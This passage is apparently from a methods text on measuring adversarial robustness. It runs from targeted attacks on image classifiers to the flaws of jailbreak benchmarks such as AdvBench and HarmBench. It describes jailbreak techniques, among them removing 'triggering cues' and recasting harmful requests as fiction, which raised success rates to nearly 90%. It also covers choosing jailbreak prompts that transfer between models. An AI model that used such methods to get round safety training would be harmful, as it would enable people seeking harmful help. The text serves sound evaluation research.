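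The other reason was that aiming at particular classes usually found more failures. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of both attacks, APGD and FAB, on classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still classifies correctly after the attack. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 classifiers with APGD and for 29 of 32 with FAB. The median reduction for APGD was about 2.5 percentage points, but for three classifiers it was more than 11.

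The reductions were uneven enough to reverse some rankings. Under untargeted APGD, a 2020 classifier by Kim and Wang had a robust accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 46.0% for an older one by Madry and colleagues. Under targeted APGD, the robust accuracy of Kim and Wang's classifier fell to 35.9%, while that of Madry and colleagues' fell only to 44.3%.

The comparison did not isolate the effect of target choice, because the untargeted attacks had five random starting points per picture while the targeted ones made nine runs. Some of the advantage may come from the additional runs. However, a test that makes more runs and covers every target can still overstate robustness if the attack on each target is poor. On MNIST, the nine runs covered every wrong class, yet targeted APGD was weaker than the untargeted version on six of nine classifiers, and targeted FAB was weaker on eight. AutoAttack compensates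 for these weaker targeted attacks on MNIST by including a different kind of attack that needs only the classifier's scores.

Croce and Hein then ran all of AutoAttack on 49 classifiers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publications had reported for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13. The choice of targets explains only part of these differences because they result from the whole set of attacks.

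### Ranking classes by distance and speed

The class with the highest score after the current one isn't always the easiest to reach. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) explain that the difficulty depends on both the gap between the current class's score and the target's, and how quickly that gap closes as the attack changes the picture.

For example, suppose class A's score is 2 points below the current class's, and each unit of change to the image closes that gap by 1 point. Class B's score is 3 points below, but each unit of change closes its gap by 3 points. Class A has the higher score, but reaching it takes 2 units of change, while reaching B takes only 1.

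MALT (short for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) calculates this for each candidate class *j*:

(*N*ₗ − *N*ⱼ) / ‖∇*N*ₗ − ∇*N*ⱼ‖.

Here *N*ₗ is the score of the current class *l*, *N*ⱼ is the score of the candidate, and ∇ is the gradient, which measures how a score responds to small changes in each pixel. A smaller result means an easier class. If the scores were linear functions of the pixel values, each speed would be constant and the ranking would be exactly right for the square-root measure of change described above. Real classifiers are not linear, but Melamed and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear over the short distances these attacks cover. Their tests on two classifiers gave some support for this. The approximation held very well for random changes to a picture and less well for changes in the direction of an attack.

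MALT ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by this formula and runs APGD against the first nine. AutoAttack targets the same number of classes but chooses them differently. For two of the ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed, the successful targets were the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores, which AutoAttack's rule would not have selected.

Across nine classifiers, robust accuracy was only 0 to 0.07 points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack. For the ImageNet classifier with the highest published robustness in the comparison, it was 59.84% instead of 59.90%, a difference of three images out of 5,000. MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and its additional successes all came from target classes outside the nine that AutoAttack tries.

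The larger benefit was speed. MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, because it used one attack instead of four.

For these classifiers, AutoAttack's choice of nine classes caused almost no overstatement of robustness that MALT could detect. Melamed and colleagues also ranked all 1,000 classes instead of 100 for one classifier, and the robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%. This suggests that ranking 100 classes was enough, but the test still attacked only nine classes per picture. Only an attack on all 999 incorrect classes would show how many pictures have a weak class that both AutoAttack and MALT miss.

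### Strong attacks can hide the difference between targets

In the tests so far, the attacker could see the classifier's internal calculations. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, studied attackers who can only submit pictures and see the resulting scores. Their attack, BASES, uses 20 other classifiers to alter each picture and adjusts the weight given to each based on the scores from the classifier under attack.

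One study tested the effect of target choice on 100 pictures from a 2017 competition, using a single victim classifier. The easiest target was the wrong class with the highest score, and the hardest was the class with the lowest. The study's text describes the third choice as a random label, but its table gives results for the preset targets that came with the pictures.

| Target | Average confidence before the attack | Success rate | Average number of queries |
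|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 |
| Preset | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Hardest | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 |

The success rates differ by three pictures, which could easily be chance. The number of queries differs more clearly. The hardest labels needed about twice as many as the easiest, although the median was one query for all three kinds of target. As with Carlini and Wagner's attack, success was so common that the targets differed mostly in the effort required.

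Weaker attacks on another classifier, VGG-19, showed a much larger gap. The P-RGF attack succeeded on 93.5% of pictures when any wrong class would do, but on almost none when it had to reach the preset class. The success rate of another attack, ODS, fell from 99.9% to 49.0%, while that of BASES fell only from 99.8% to 95.9%. How robust a classifier looks against attacks aimed at a particular class can therefore depend on which attack is used.

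Practical limits also determined which targets Cai and colleagues could use for TREMBA, one of the rival attacks. TREMBA requires a separate trained program for every target class, which is impractical for 1,000 classes, so they tested it on six classes for which trained programs already existed. Its 89.2% success rate on VGG-19 is for those six targets, while the other attacks were tested on the preset ones. The six were not chosen for being easy or hard, but they still may not be typical.

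### The choice of pictures matters too

Each test of a targeted attack pairs a target class with a starting picture, and the picture can be easy or hard as well. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, using seven classifiers, two of them vision transformers. They kept only the ImageNet validation pictures that all seven classified correctly, which left 19,025, about 38% of the set.

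The researchers measured how often an altered picture made with one classifier would also fool another, which is called transfer. They tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven classifiers with two attacks, for a total of 1,598,100 attempts. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each attack aimed at a random wrong class. If it failed, the researchers tried another class, up to five times, to avoid unusually difficult combinations of picture and class. The results therefore lean towards easier targets. A transfer counted as successful if the second classifier gave any wrong answer.

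Of the 19,025 pictures, 3,445 never transferred between any pair of classifiers, while about 1,213, which Ozbulak and colleagues call fragile, transferred more than 25 times out of a possible 42. Even without an attack, random noise or a change in contrast, within the same limit on pixel changes as PGD, made at least one classifier misread 9,392 pictures, or 49%. An attack tested on such pictures gets credit for failures that noise alone could have caused.

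Most studies that use ImageNet attack only a subset of its pictures, and 1,000 seems to be the most common number. To see how much the subset matters, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 pictures at random from the 19,025 and recorded the transfer rate between the two vision transformers. They repeated this 10,000 times. With PGD, the rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

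Chance explains almost all of that 12.5-point difference. With an average rate of 44.7%, the rates in random samples of 1,000 pictures have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 such samples should therefore differ by about 12 points even if nothing is wrong with the pictures. Two researchers who each draw one sample would get rates less than about 4 points apart 95% of the time.

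Selected subsets provide much stronger evidence. Ozbulak and colleagues wanted to predict, with little computation, which pictures were fragile, so they divided the classifier's second-highest probability for each picture by its highest. A ratio near 1 means the classifier was almost undecided before anyone altered the picture. They sorted the pictures by this ratio and repeated the 10,000 draws within each group.

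| Pictures drawn from | Average transfer, PGD | Lowest and highest draw, PGD | Average transfer, Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,025 | 44.7% | 38.7–51.2% | 14.6% |
| Lowest tenth by ratio | 27.5% | 23.2–30.8% | 3.8% |
| Lowest quarter | 32.2% | 27.7–37.2% | 5.3% |
| Highest quarter | 63.0% | 57.9–69.7% | 30.8% |
| Highest tenth | 72.8% | 69.2–77.4% | 44.2% |

Chance cannot explain these differences, because every draw from the highest tenth was far above every draw from the lowest. The gap was even wider for transfer from one of the transformers to AlexNet, an older classifier, where PGD succeeded on 1.7% of pictures in the lowest tenth and 88.2% in the highest.

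The paper warns that some subsets can lead to misleading conclusions. Suppose a researcher tests an undefended classifier on pictures from the highest quarter in the table and a defended one on pictures from the lowest. Transfer falls from 63.0% to 32.2%, so the defence appears to halve the success rate even if it does nothing. The paper shows a similar effect with two real subsets, the pictures that noise alone could change and the 6,188 that only an attack could change. Both contain thousands of pictures, but their transfer rates were completely different.

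Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing pictures from both ends of the ranking to make results more stable. When they removed the top and bottom quarters, the difference between the highest and lowest random samples fell from 12.5 points to 7.6. The removal alone hardly explains so large a drop. When each picture either transfers or doesn't, the variation between random samples depends only on the average rate, the sample size and the pool size, which would still predict a difference of about 11 points. The removal also lowered the average from 44.7% to 42.0%, and the new figure describes only pictures of medium difficulty. A researcher who wants the rate for all pictures would do better to draw more of them at random and use the same ones for every classifier.

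The study also found that, for a typical starting class, nearly 60% of the altered pictures ended up in just five wrong classes. These were usually similar in meaning to the starting class, such as another breed of dog. An untargeted test counts a confusion between two breeds as a full failure, although a user may not care about it. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast this with a self-driving car that fails to identify a person. Testing with the easiest target gives the most cautious estimate of how often an attacker can cause some error, but it may be a poor guide to the errors that do the most damage.

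### From wrong classes to harmful requests

None of these experiments involved a language model, and some of the methods do not apply to language models. There is no complete list of harmful requests, so a tester cannot calculate the chance of missing a uniquely weak one, which was possible in the ImageNet example.

A tester who samples at random from a specified target distribution can calculate how likely the sample is to miss a rare kind of request. If one kind makes up 0.1% of the distribution, a random sample of 200 will contain none of it with probability 0.999^200, or about 82%. Testers can't do this calculation for most benchmarks, because those are selected splits.

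It is also harder to choose a language model's likely weak points in advance. A classifier scores every wrong class for the same picture, so AutoAttack and MALT can rank the targets before attacking them. A language model does not produce a list of all possible harmful requests with a score for each. Harm categories and languages form finite lists, so a tester can try every entry and report the worst-regime rate. But each entry contains countless requests, so its rate is an estimate from a sample, whereas a classifier, a picture and a wrong class define a single test.

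The results on attack strength and fragile pictures seem more likely to have counterparts in language models, because they do not depend on a finite list. A weak jailbreak might succeed in one harm category and fail in another, while a stronger one succeeds in both. A tester who tried only the weak one would report a difference in robustness that disappears under the stronger one. Some requests may also be so close to the boundary of what a model refuses that a harmless rewording gets an answer. Sending each request in a few ordinary rewordings, without any attack, would show how many of a benchmark's failures happen this way.

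## What is in the standard sets of harmful requests

Researchers who test language models usually take their harmful requests from a published list. They rarely define a population of such requests and draw a fresh sample from it. The same few lists appear in many papers, and each has defects. Most of these defects push the measured failure rate in a known direction, so a reader who knows which list a score comes from can often tell whether it overstates or understates a model's robustness.

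AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. Zou and colleagues released it in 2023 with an automated jailbreaking attack. They wrote some examples by hand and had a language model without safety training generate more like them. Each request comes with a scripted opening that agrees to help, because the attack searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with those words.

Running such an attack on all 520 requests takes a lot of computation, so many papers use only 50 of them. Chao and colleagues picked the best-known subset of 50 by hand for another 2023 paper, which introduced an attack that needs less computation.

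HarmBench followed in 2024, with 400 text requests that Mazeika and colleagues based on the usage policies of AI companies. Of these, 200 are plain requests, known as the standard set, 100 come with a passage of background text, and 100 ask for copyrighted material.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has only 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. About half are original, and the rest come from earlier lists, including AdvBench. JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject.

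All of these lists consist mainly of short, single-message requests in English. AdvBench and HarmBench have no matching harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on them. JailbreakBench includes matching harmless requests, but its ten harmful requests per category are too few to estimate a category's failure rate precisely. If a model fails on one of the ten, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

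The lists also share some of their contents. StrongREJECT, a newer list of 313 requests, includes 25 taken directly from AdvBench. If a model does well on several of these lists, the results are not independent evidence that it is robust.

Researchers still rely heavily on these lists. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or one of four lists derived from them. A paper can cite a list without using it, but several 2026 papers discussed above did use these lists. Zhang's study of judges used HarmBench, Dherin and colleagues started from JailbreakBench, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used 50 requests from AdvBench. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, even AI companies with large private test sets report results on the public ones so that outsiders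 can make comparisons.

### Near-duplicates

Many requests in AdvBench ask for almost the same thing in almost the same words. Golchin and Wetter measured this with a program that converts each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. They used these numbers to score the similarity of every pair, with a maximum of 1, and counted pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates.

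At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-duplicate in the set. At 0.99, where the texts are practically identical, more than 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. In HarmBench's standard set, duplicates made up only 16% of the requests at 0.85, but this was still over four times the share in an equally large sample of mathematics problems.

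The comparison with mathematics problems may exaggerate the difference, because each problem is a short story with its own names and numbers, while most harmful requests are one-line commands that often begin with the same few words. Golchin and Wetter chose a program that is less sensitive to shared openings, but no threshold cleanly separates a repeated request from two requests on the same topic. In their own experiments, they used a threshold of 0.9 and kept one request from each group of duplicates. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests and all 200 in HarmBench's standard set.

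Duplicates make a score less precise than the length of the list suggests. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the other versions too, so testing them adds little information. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they calculate an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the number of requests, *m* is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. AdvBench has 520 requests in 207 groups, or about 2.5 per group. The effective sample size is 207 if the model always treats duplicates alike (ρ = 1), and about 296 if ρ is 0.5.

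This formula assumes that all groups are the same size. When some are much larger than others, the effective sample size is even smaller. With ρ equal to 1, the effective sample size is *n*² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. If 157 of the 207 groups contain a single request each and the other 50 share the remaining 363 equally, the sum of the squares is about 2,792, and the effective sample size is 520² / 2,792, or about 97.

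For a model with a measured failure rate of 10%, the usual 95% margin of error is 2.6 percentage points with 520 independent requests, 4.1 points with an effective sample of 207, and 6.0 points with an effective sample of 97. A tester who ignores the duplicates will report a margin that is much too narrow.

Duplicates also bias the score, because a request that appears in 20 versions counts 20 times. Failing on all 20 adds 3.8 points to a model's ASR, compared with 0.2 for a request that appears once. The direction of the bias depends on which requests are repeated. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer, because several versions of a request that a model handles well can dominate the score. This is plausible for AdvBench, since most models refuse nearly everything on it, but a model that fails on one of the repeated requests would look less safe than it is.

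Random subsets can also contain duplicates. In the example with 50 large groups, a random draw of 50 requests would contain only about 41 different ones on average. Picking the subset by hand can avoid this, but then the score also depends on the picker's judgement. It is simpler to keep all the requests and give each group of duplicates the same total weight.

### Obvious wording

Many requests on the standard lists state their criminal purpose openly, which a person who wanted help with a crime would have a reason to avoid. Golchin and Wetter call the words and phrases that reveal this purpose "triggering cues". Some, such as "steal", sound bad in almost any context, while others, such as "without getting caught" or "step-by-step", are suspicious only alongside a harmful aim.

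The evidence that the lists contain too many of these cues is fairly informal. Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench and HarmBench, removed common words and instruction words such as "write", plotted the 40 most frequent single words, pairs and triples, and marked the cues by their own judgement. They did not report what share of the requests contained a cue, or compare the lists with requests from real people who wanted harmful help. Their claim that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write this way is reasonable, but the word counts do not test it.

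Their experiment provides stronger evidence. They gave GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, eight hand-written examples of how to reword a request and had it reword the rest. The rewording replaced cues with neutral language and moved the request from the real world to a fictional setting, such as a game. Ten models then answered the original and reworded requests, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The table shows the ASRs for six of the models and the average for all ten.

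| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Average of ten models | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

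The result was similar on 288 requests from StrongREJECT, a list that Golchin and Wetter had not used when they designed the method. The average rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

The original scores also poorly predicted which models would withstand the reworded requests. GPT-4o looked far more robust than Grok 4 on the original HarmBench requests, but it failed more often than Grok 4 on the reworded ones. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two HarmBench scores is −0.03. On AdvBench it is 0.34, but with only ten models that could easily be chance.

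Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse the original requests largely because of the cues. Their experiment can't show this, because it removed the cues and also put each request into a story, which is a familiar jailbreak that might have worked even with all the cues left in. Separating the two effects would require two more versions of each request, one with neutral wording in a real setting and one with the original wording in a fictional setting.

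The scoring also changed. For an original request, the judge checked only whether the answer was unsafe. For a reworded one, it compared the answer with a description of the original harmful aim, and the answer also had to be practical in the real world. On AdvBench, this last requirement lowered the success rate for reworded requests only slightly, from 88.2% to 87.5%.

Judge error is unlikely to explain the rise. The judge's safety verdicts matched the majority of three human experts on 90 of 100 randomly chosen answers. This is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because if most of those answers were unsafe, a judge that called every answer unsafe would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. But even if the judge was wrong about 10% of the answers and every error was a false alarm, the average for reworded AdvBench requests would still be about 78%, far above 3.9%.

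The original and reworded rates also measure different things. The 3.9% rate on the original requests fairly describes what happens when someone asks AdvBench's questions openly. It is misleading when a developer presents it as resistance to people seeking harmful help, because many of them will not ask openly. Used that way, AdvBench and HarmBench overstate robustness. How much of the overstatement comes from the cues alone is unknown, though later experiments with other kinds of wording give some evidence.

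Golchin and Wetter also let GPT-5.1 revise failed requests and try again. The average ASR was 96.5% on AdvBench after two further rounds and 91.6% on HarmBench after four. Because the attacker had several tries per target, these figures are not comparable with the one-try rates in the table.

### Scripted openings

The scripted openings that come with the requests can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many automated attacks search for text that makes the model begin its answer with the scripted opening, and nearly all these openings follow the same pattern. Beyer and colleagues point out that models differ in how they naturally begin a helpful answer. If a model would begin differently, the scripted opening is harder to force, and the attack may run out of attempts even though the model might have given the same harmful help after a different first line.

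Developers can also train a model against the scripts. Beyer and colleagues cite R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues trained against an attack that uses them. R2D2 is fairly resistant to other attacks that use the same scripts, but it remains vulnerable to one in which a language model rewrites the request, which depends much less on the script. A tester who ran only the first kind of attack would overestimate how much R2D2 helps.

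### Requests that are not harmful

The opposite error occurs when a list contains requests that a model may reasonably answer. Each answer counts as a successful attack, so the model's measured robustness is too low.

A large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues used 160 requests of its own, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of five AI companies. When each request was sent undisguised and only once, the ASR ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% or more. Rates that high suggest that either the models had very weak safety training or something was wrong with the requests.

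Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that the policies would not forbid under any reasonable interpretation. The adult content category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked all ten requests in the "political activities" category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering one request would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and answering the other seven would be borderline.

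Most of the borderline requests begin with "Can you", so they can be read as questions about what the model can do. One asks whether the model can provide persuasive scripts for calling voters. Llama 3 replied with a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. This reply breaks the rule only if a script that isn't aimed at any particular group counts as prohibited campaign material. Another request mentions campaign materials but not politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request.

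Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. Suppose another model also refuses that request but answers the other nine. Its ASR in this category is 90%, but its actual failure rate depends on which requests count as harmful. The rate is 0 out of 1 if only the clear violation counts, and 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, if the seven borderline requests count too.

Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call this misleading, because most of the requests in the category do not clearly ask for anything that OpenAI prohibits.

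The size of the bias is easy to calculate when the share of harmless requests is known. Let *h* be that share, and suppose the model answers all of them. If it fails on a fraction α of the harmful requests, then

ASR = *h* + (1 − *h*)α.

If a fifth of the requests on the list are harmless, and the model answers all of those and 5% of the harmful ones, the ASR is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, almost five times the actual rate. This calculation can't correct Chu and colleagues' figures because the full audit covers only one of the 16 categories, political activities, which may have a larger share of harmless requests than the others.

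Harmless requests in a list of supposedly harmful ones also bias comparisons in favour of models that refuse too much. A model that refuses dating advice scores better on such a list than one that gives it, although the second model is more useful and no less safe. Testing both models on a separate set of clearly harmless requests, such as those in JailbreakBench, would show which one refuses too much.

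AdvBench has a milder version of this problem. Beyer and colleagues note that some of its questions concern drugs that are illegal only in some countries, so developers may disagree about whether a model should answer. They recommend restricting lists to requests that most or all developers consider harmful, as StrongREJECT tried to do by combining the rules of several companies. This makes comparisons between developers fairer, but it removes harms on which companies disagree, so the score doesn't measure how a model handles them.

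### Too few requests to tell models apart

Even a list without duplicates or harmless requests gives an uncertain result when it is short. Most lists that researchers use for jailbreaking contain 100 to 500 requests, according to Beyer and colleagues. They calculate that if a model fails on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The table applies the same method to other list lengths. The last column shows the highest failure rate compatible with a test in which the model never failed.

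| Number of requests | Example | 95% interval if the model fails on half | Upper limit if it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Smallest subset that Beyer and colleagues mention | 33.8–66.2% | 8.8% |
| 50 | AdvBench subset | 35.5–64.5% | 7.1% |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | 39.8–60.2% | 3.6% |
| 200 | HarmBench, standard set | 42.9–57.1% | 1.8% |
| 400 | HarmBench, all text requests | 45.0–55.0% | 0.9% |
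| 520 | AdvBench, if all requests were independent | 45.6–54.4% | 0.7% |

A developer who reports no failures on 50 requests has therefore not ruled out a 7% failure rate. These intervals also assume that the requests are a random sample from the target distribution and that the model answers a given request the same way every time. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be much larger, because models usually choose their words partly at random and real requests differ from the ones on the lists.

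Uncertainty this large can affect important conclusions. An OpenAI paper on training models to reason about safety rules used large private test sets as well as public ones. Beyer and colleagues re-examined the paper and found that some of its main results would not have been statistically significant with the public sets alone.

Researchers make the problem worse when they shorten the lists further. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger lists, usually to save computing time, concentrate on harder requests or drop poor ones. Many of these papers included little explanation of how the requests were chosen, and some included none. Models fail more often on harder requests, so a subset of them makes a model look less robust than the full list would. Without knowing how researchers chose a subset, readers can't tell whether its score overstates or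 understates robustness.

### Risks that the lists leave out

The requests on a list also limit which failures a test can find. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well their makers had understood the risk in advance. Of these, 170 use prepared tests that cover only known kinds of failure. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind, for instance by having a program vary the requests. Five examine problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as data that differ from the training data. Only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

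The same review found that 186 of the benchmarks use fixed data and 143 test only single exchanges. A person can spread a harmful request over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming, and a list of one-message requests will miss failures of this kind. Only 72 of the benchmarks, fewer than half, explicitly state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues assigned the categories by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as rough.

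Golchin and Wetter are less worried about topics. They think most safety datasets cover a good range of topics and mainly lack variety in the requests within each one. The two views are compatible, because a list can include fraud, malware and harassment and still contain only short, blunt, English requests about each.

Missing regimes can bias an average in either direction, because the model may fail more or less often on them than on the regimes the list covers. They can bias the worst-regime rate only by making the model look more robust than it is.

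HarmBench covers requests that range from copyright to weapons, but its headline result is a single attack success rate (ASR) for all of them. Yu and colleagues object that this hides large differences in risk.

### What a small fixed list is good for

The main argument for short lists is that they require less computation. Beyer and colleagues count about 256,000 model runs per request for Zou and colleagues' attack at its usual settings. Testing one model on all of AdvBench would take about 133 million runs, compared with 12.8 million for a subset of 50 requests. Chao and colleagues' attack needs fewer runs, but still about 60,000 per request. If every study had to use thousands of requests, many university researchers could not afford the computing.

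When an attack has a large effect, such as raising the ASR from 5% to 90%, a short list is also enough to show that it works on the listed requests. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed almost every time.

Small differences between models take many more requests to detect. If one model fails on 10% of requests and another on 5%, a tester would need about 430 independent requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is more than twice the number of distinct requests that Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench and almost nine times the size of the popular subset. Giving both models the same requests may reduce the number somewhat, because some of the variation between requests cancels out. As safety training improves and failure rates on these lists approach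 zero, more comparisons will involve differences this small.

The second argument for using a subset is that it makes results comparable. If two papers use the same 50 requests, readers can compare their results without worrying that one had an easier list. But different papers often choose their own subsets. Beyer and colleagues argue that a subset then saves less work than it seems to, because anyone who wants a fair comparison must run all the earlier methods again on the new subset.

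Scores are comparable only if the rest of the test matches as well. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one model with several versions of the model's standard message format, numerical precision and rules for filtering symbols. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these versions, but the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without the model's usual system message. Even if two papers use identical requests, the gap between their scores could therefore be larger than the real difference between the models.

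A developer can also run a fixed list of requests before and after changing a model to see whether it now answers any that it used to refuse. This test becomes less useful once the list is public, because developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which the test questions enter the training data between two versions of a system, so the two scores are no longer comparable even though the procedure is identical.

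Beyer and colleagues also consider that flawed tests may do little harm. Other areas of machine learning have progressed rapidly with imperfect benchmarks, and improvements in model design that worked on one dataset often worked on others. This gives some reason to trust a large improvement on AdvBench, but less than in those areas, because people who want harmful help can change their requests when a model learns to refuse the old ones.

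These arguments support using short lists to find failures more than to show safety. If a request is harmful and the judge is right, a single harmful answer proves that the model can fail, however the tester chose the request. A low failure rate on a short public list is much weaker evidence of safety, because it may result from the requests' obvious wording, training on the list or luck.

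## Splits chosen after seeing how models perform

Researchers who shorten a list of harmful requests often keep the hardest ones, which they usually identify by running models on them. Choosing targets according to how models performed on them is called selection on the outcome.

Selection by topic is different because someone chooses the targets before any model has answered. A list of fraud requests gives a biased estimate of a model's overall failure rate only if the model fails more or less often on fraud than on other subjects. Selecting targets by outcome almost guarantees a bias, because whether a target enters the split depends on whether models failed on it.

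The makers of a benchmark may keep only the items that models fail, which understates robustness. A researcher studying an unexpected behaviour may try many scenarios and keep only those where it appears, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is. A developer may adjust a defence until it does well on a set of targets and then report its score on those targets, which overstates robustness.

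### The winner's curse

Choosing a split by its results causes errors even when all the splits are equally good. If a model's true failure rate is 20% on each of ten random splits of 50 targets, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The lowest of the ten rates will average between 11% and 12%, and the highest about 29%.

This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. A developer could report the lowest rate, and the inventor of an attack could report the highest. Both rates would come from honest tests, even though the highest is more than twice the lowest. The usual margins of error don't account for this selection. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so the chance that at least one of ten independent intervals misses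 it is about 40%.

The same thing happens when a developer tests ten versions of a safety instruction on 50 targets each and keeps the best. If none of the versions has any effect and their results are independent, the best one will still seem to cut the failure rate from 20% to about 12%. The error is usually smaller when all ten are tested on the same 50 targets, because some targets are hard under every version, which makes the results vary less between versions.

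Larger splits reduce the winner's curse. With 500 targets in each of the ten splits, the lowest and highest rates average about 17% and 23%. But larger splits don't help when the selected targets really are harder than the others. Running the model a second time shows how much of the difficulty is real.

Suppose a tester runs a model once on 1,000 targets, keeps the 200 or so that it fails, and then runs it again on those. The result depends on how the failures are spread:

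| Chance of failure on each target | First run, all targets | Second run, kept targets | Fresh targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every target | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% on half the targets, 0% on the rest | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% on 200 targets, 0% on the rest | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the first row, the model failed on the kept targets only by chance. In the last row, they are real weak spots that the model will fail on however often the tester repeats the test. In all three cases, fresh targets from the same population give the correct rate of 20%.

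The covariance identity applies here too. Let *p* be the model's chance of failing on a given target and α the average of *p* over all targets. Since a target is kept with probability *p*, the expected failure rate on the second run is

avg(*p*²) / α = α + Var(*p*) / α,

where Var is the variance. If *q* is a second model's chance of failing on the same target, and β is the average of *q*, then the second model's expected failure rate on the targets that the first model failed is

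avg(*pq*) / α = β + Cov(*p*, *q*) / α.

The kept targets are therefore harder than average for the second model only if the two models tend to fail on the same targets. Even then, the comparison can be unfair. Suppose models X and Y each always fail on 200 of the 1,000 targets, with 80 in common. A split made of X's failures gives X a failure rate of 100% and Y a rate of 40%, although the two are equally robust on the full set.

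### Jailbreak prompts selected for success

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested how far difficulty carries over between language models. They started from HarmBench's standard set of 200 requests and used existing attack methods to produce a large pool of disguised versions. From this pool they chose 500 prompts based on how well they worked on four small open models, called the development models. They then tested the chosen prompts on ten other models that had not been used in the selection.

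Zhang and colleagues selected 500 prompts from the pool in several ways. In one, they kept the prompts that had broken the most development models, out of four. In another, they went through the 200 requests in turn, taking the most successful remaining prompt for each. In a third, they took the best prompt for every request and filled the remaining places with the most successful of the other prompts. For comparison, they also drew 500 prompts at random.

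| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Average ASR on the ten test models | Pairs of models told apart, out of 45 | Original requests included | Requests that broke a model at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 | 95% | 66.7% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 | 100% | 85.4% |
| Best for each request, then most models broken | 80.3% | 34 | 100% | 81.0% |

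The third column counts the pairs of models whose 95% intervals did not overlap. The last column gives the share of the 200 requests for which at least one prompt succeeded against a model, averaged over the ten models.

Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 28.7 points, with the same pool and the same test models. The test models weren't used to choose the prompts, so luck on the development models can't explain the increase. Prompts that break several small models also tend to break others, which means that much of their difficulty is real and shared across models.

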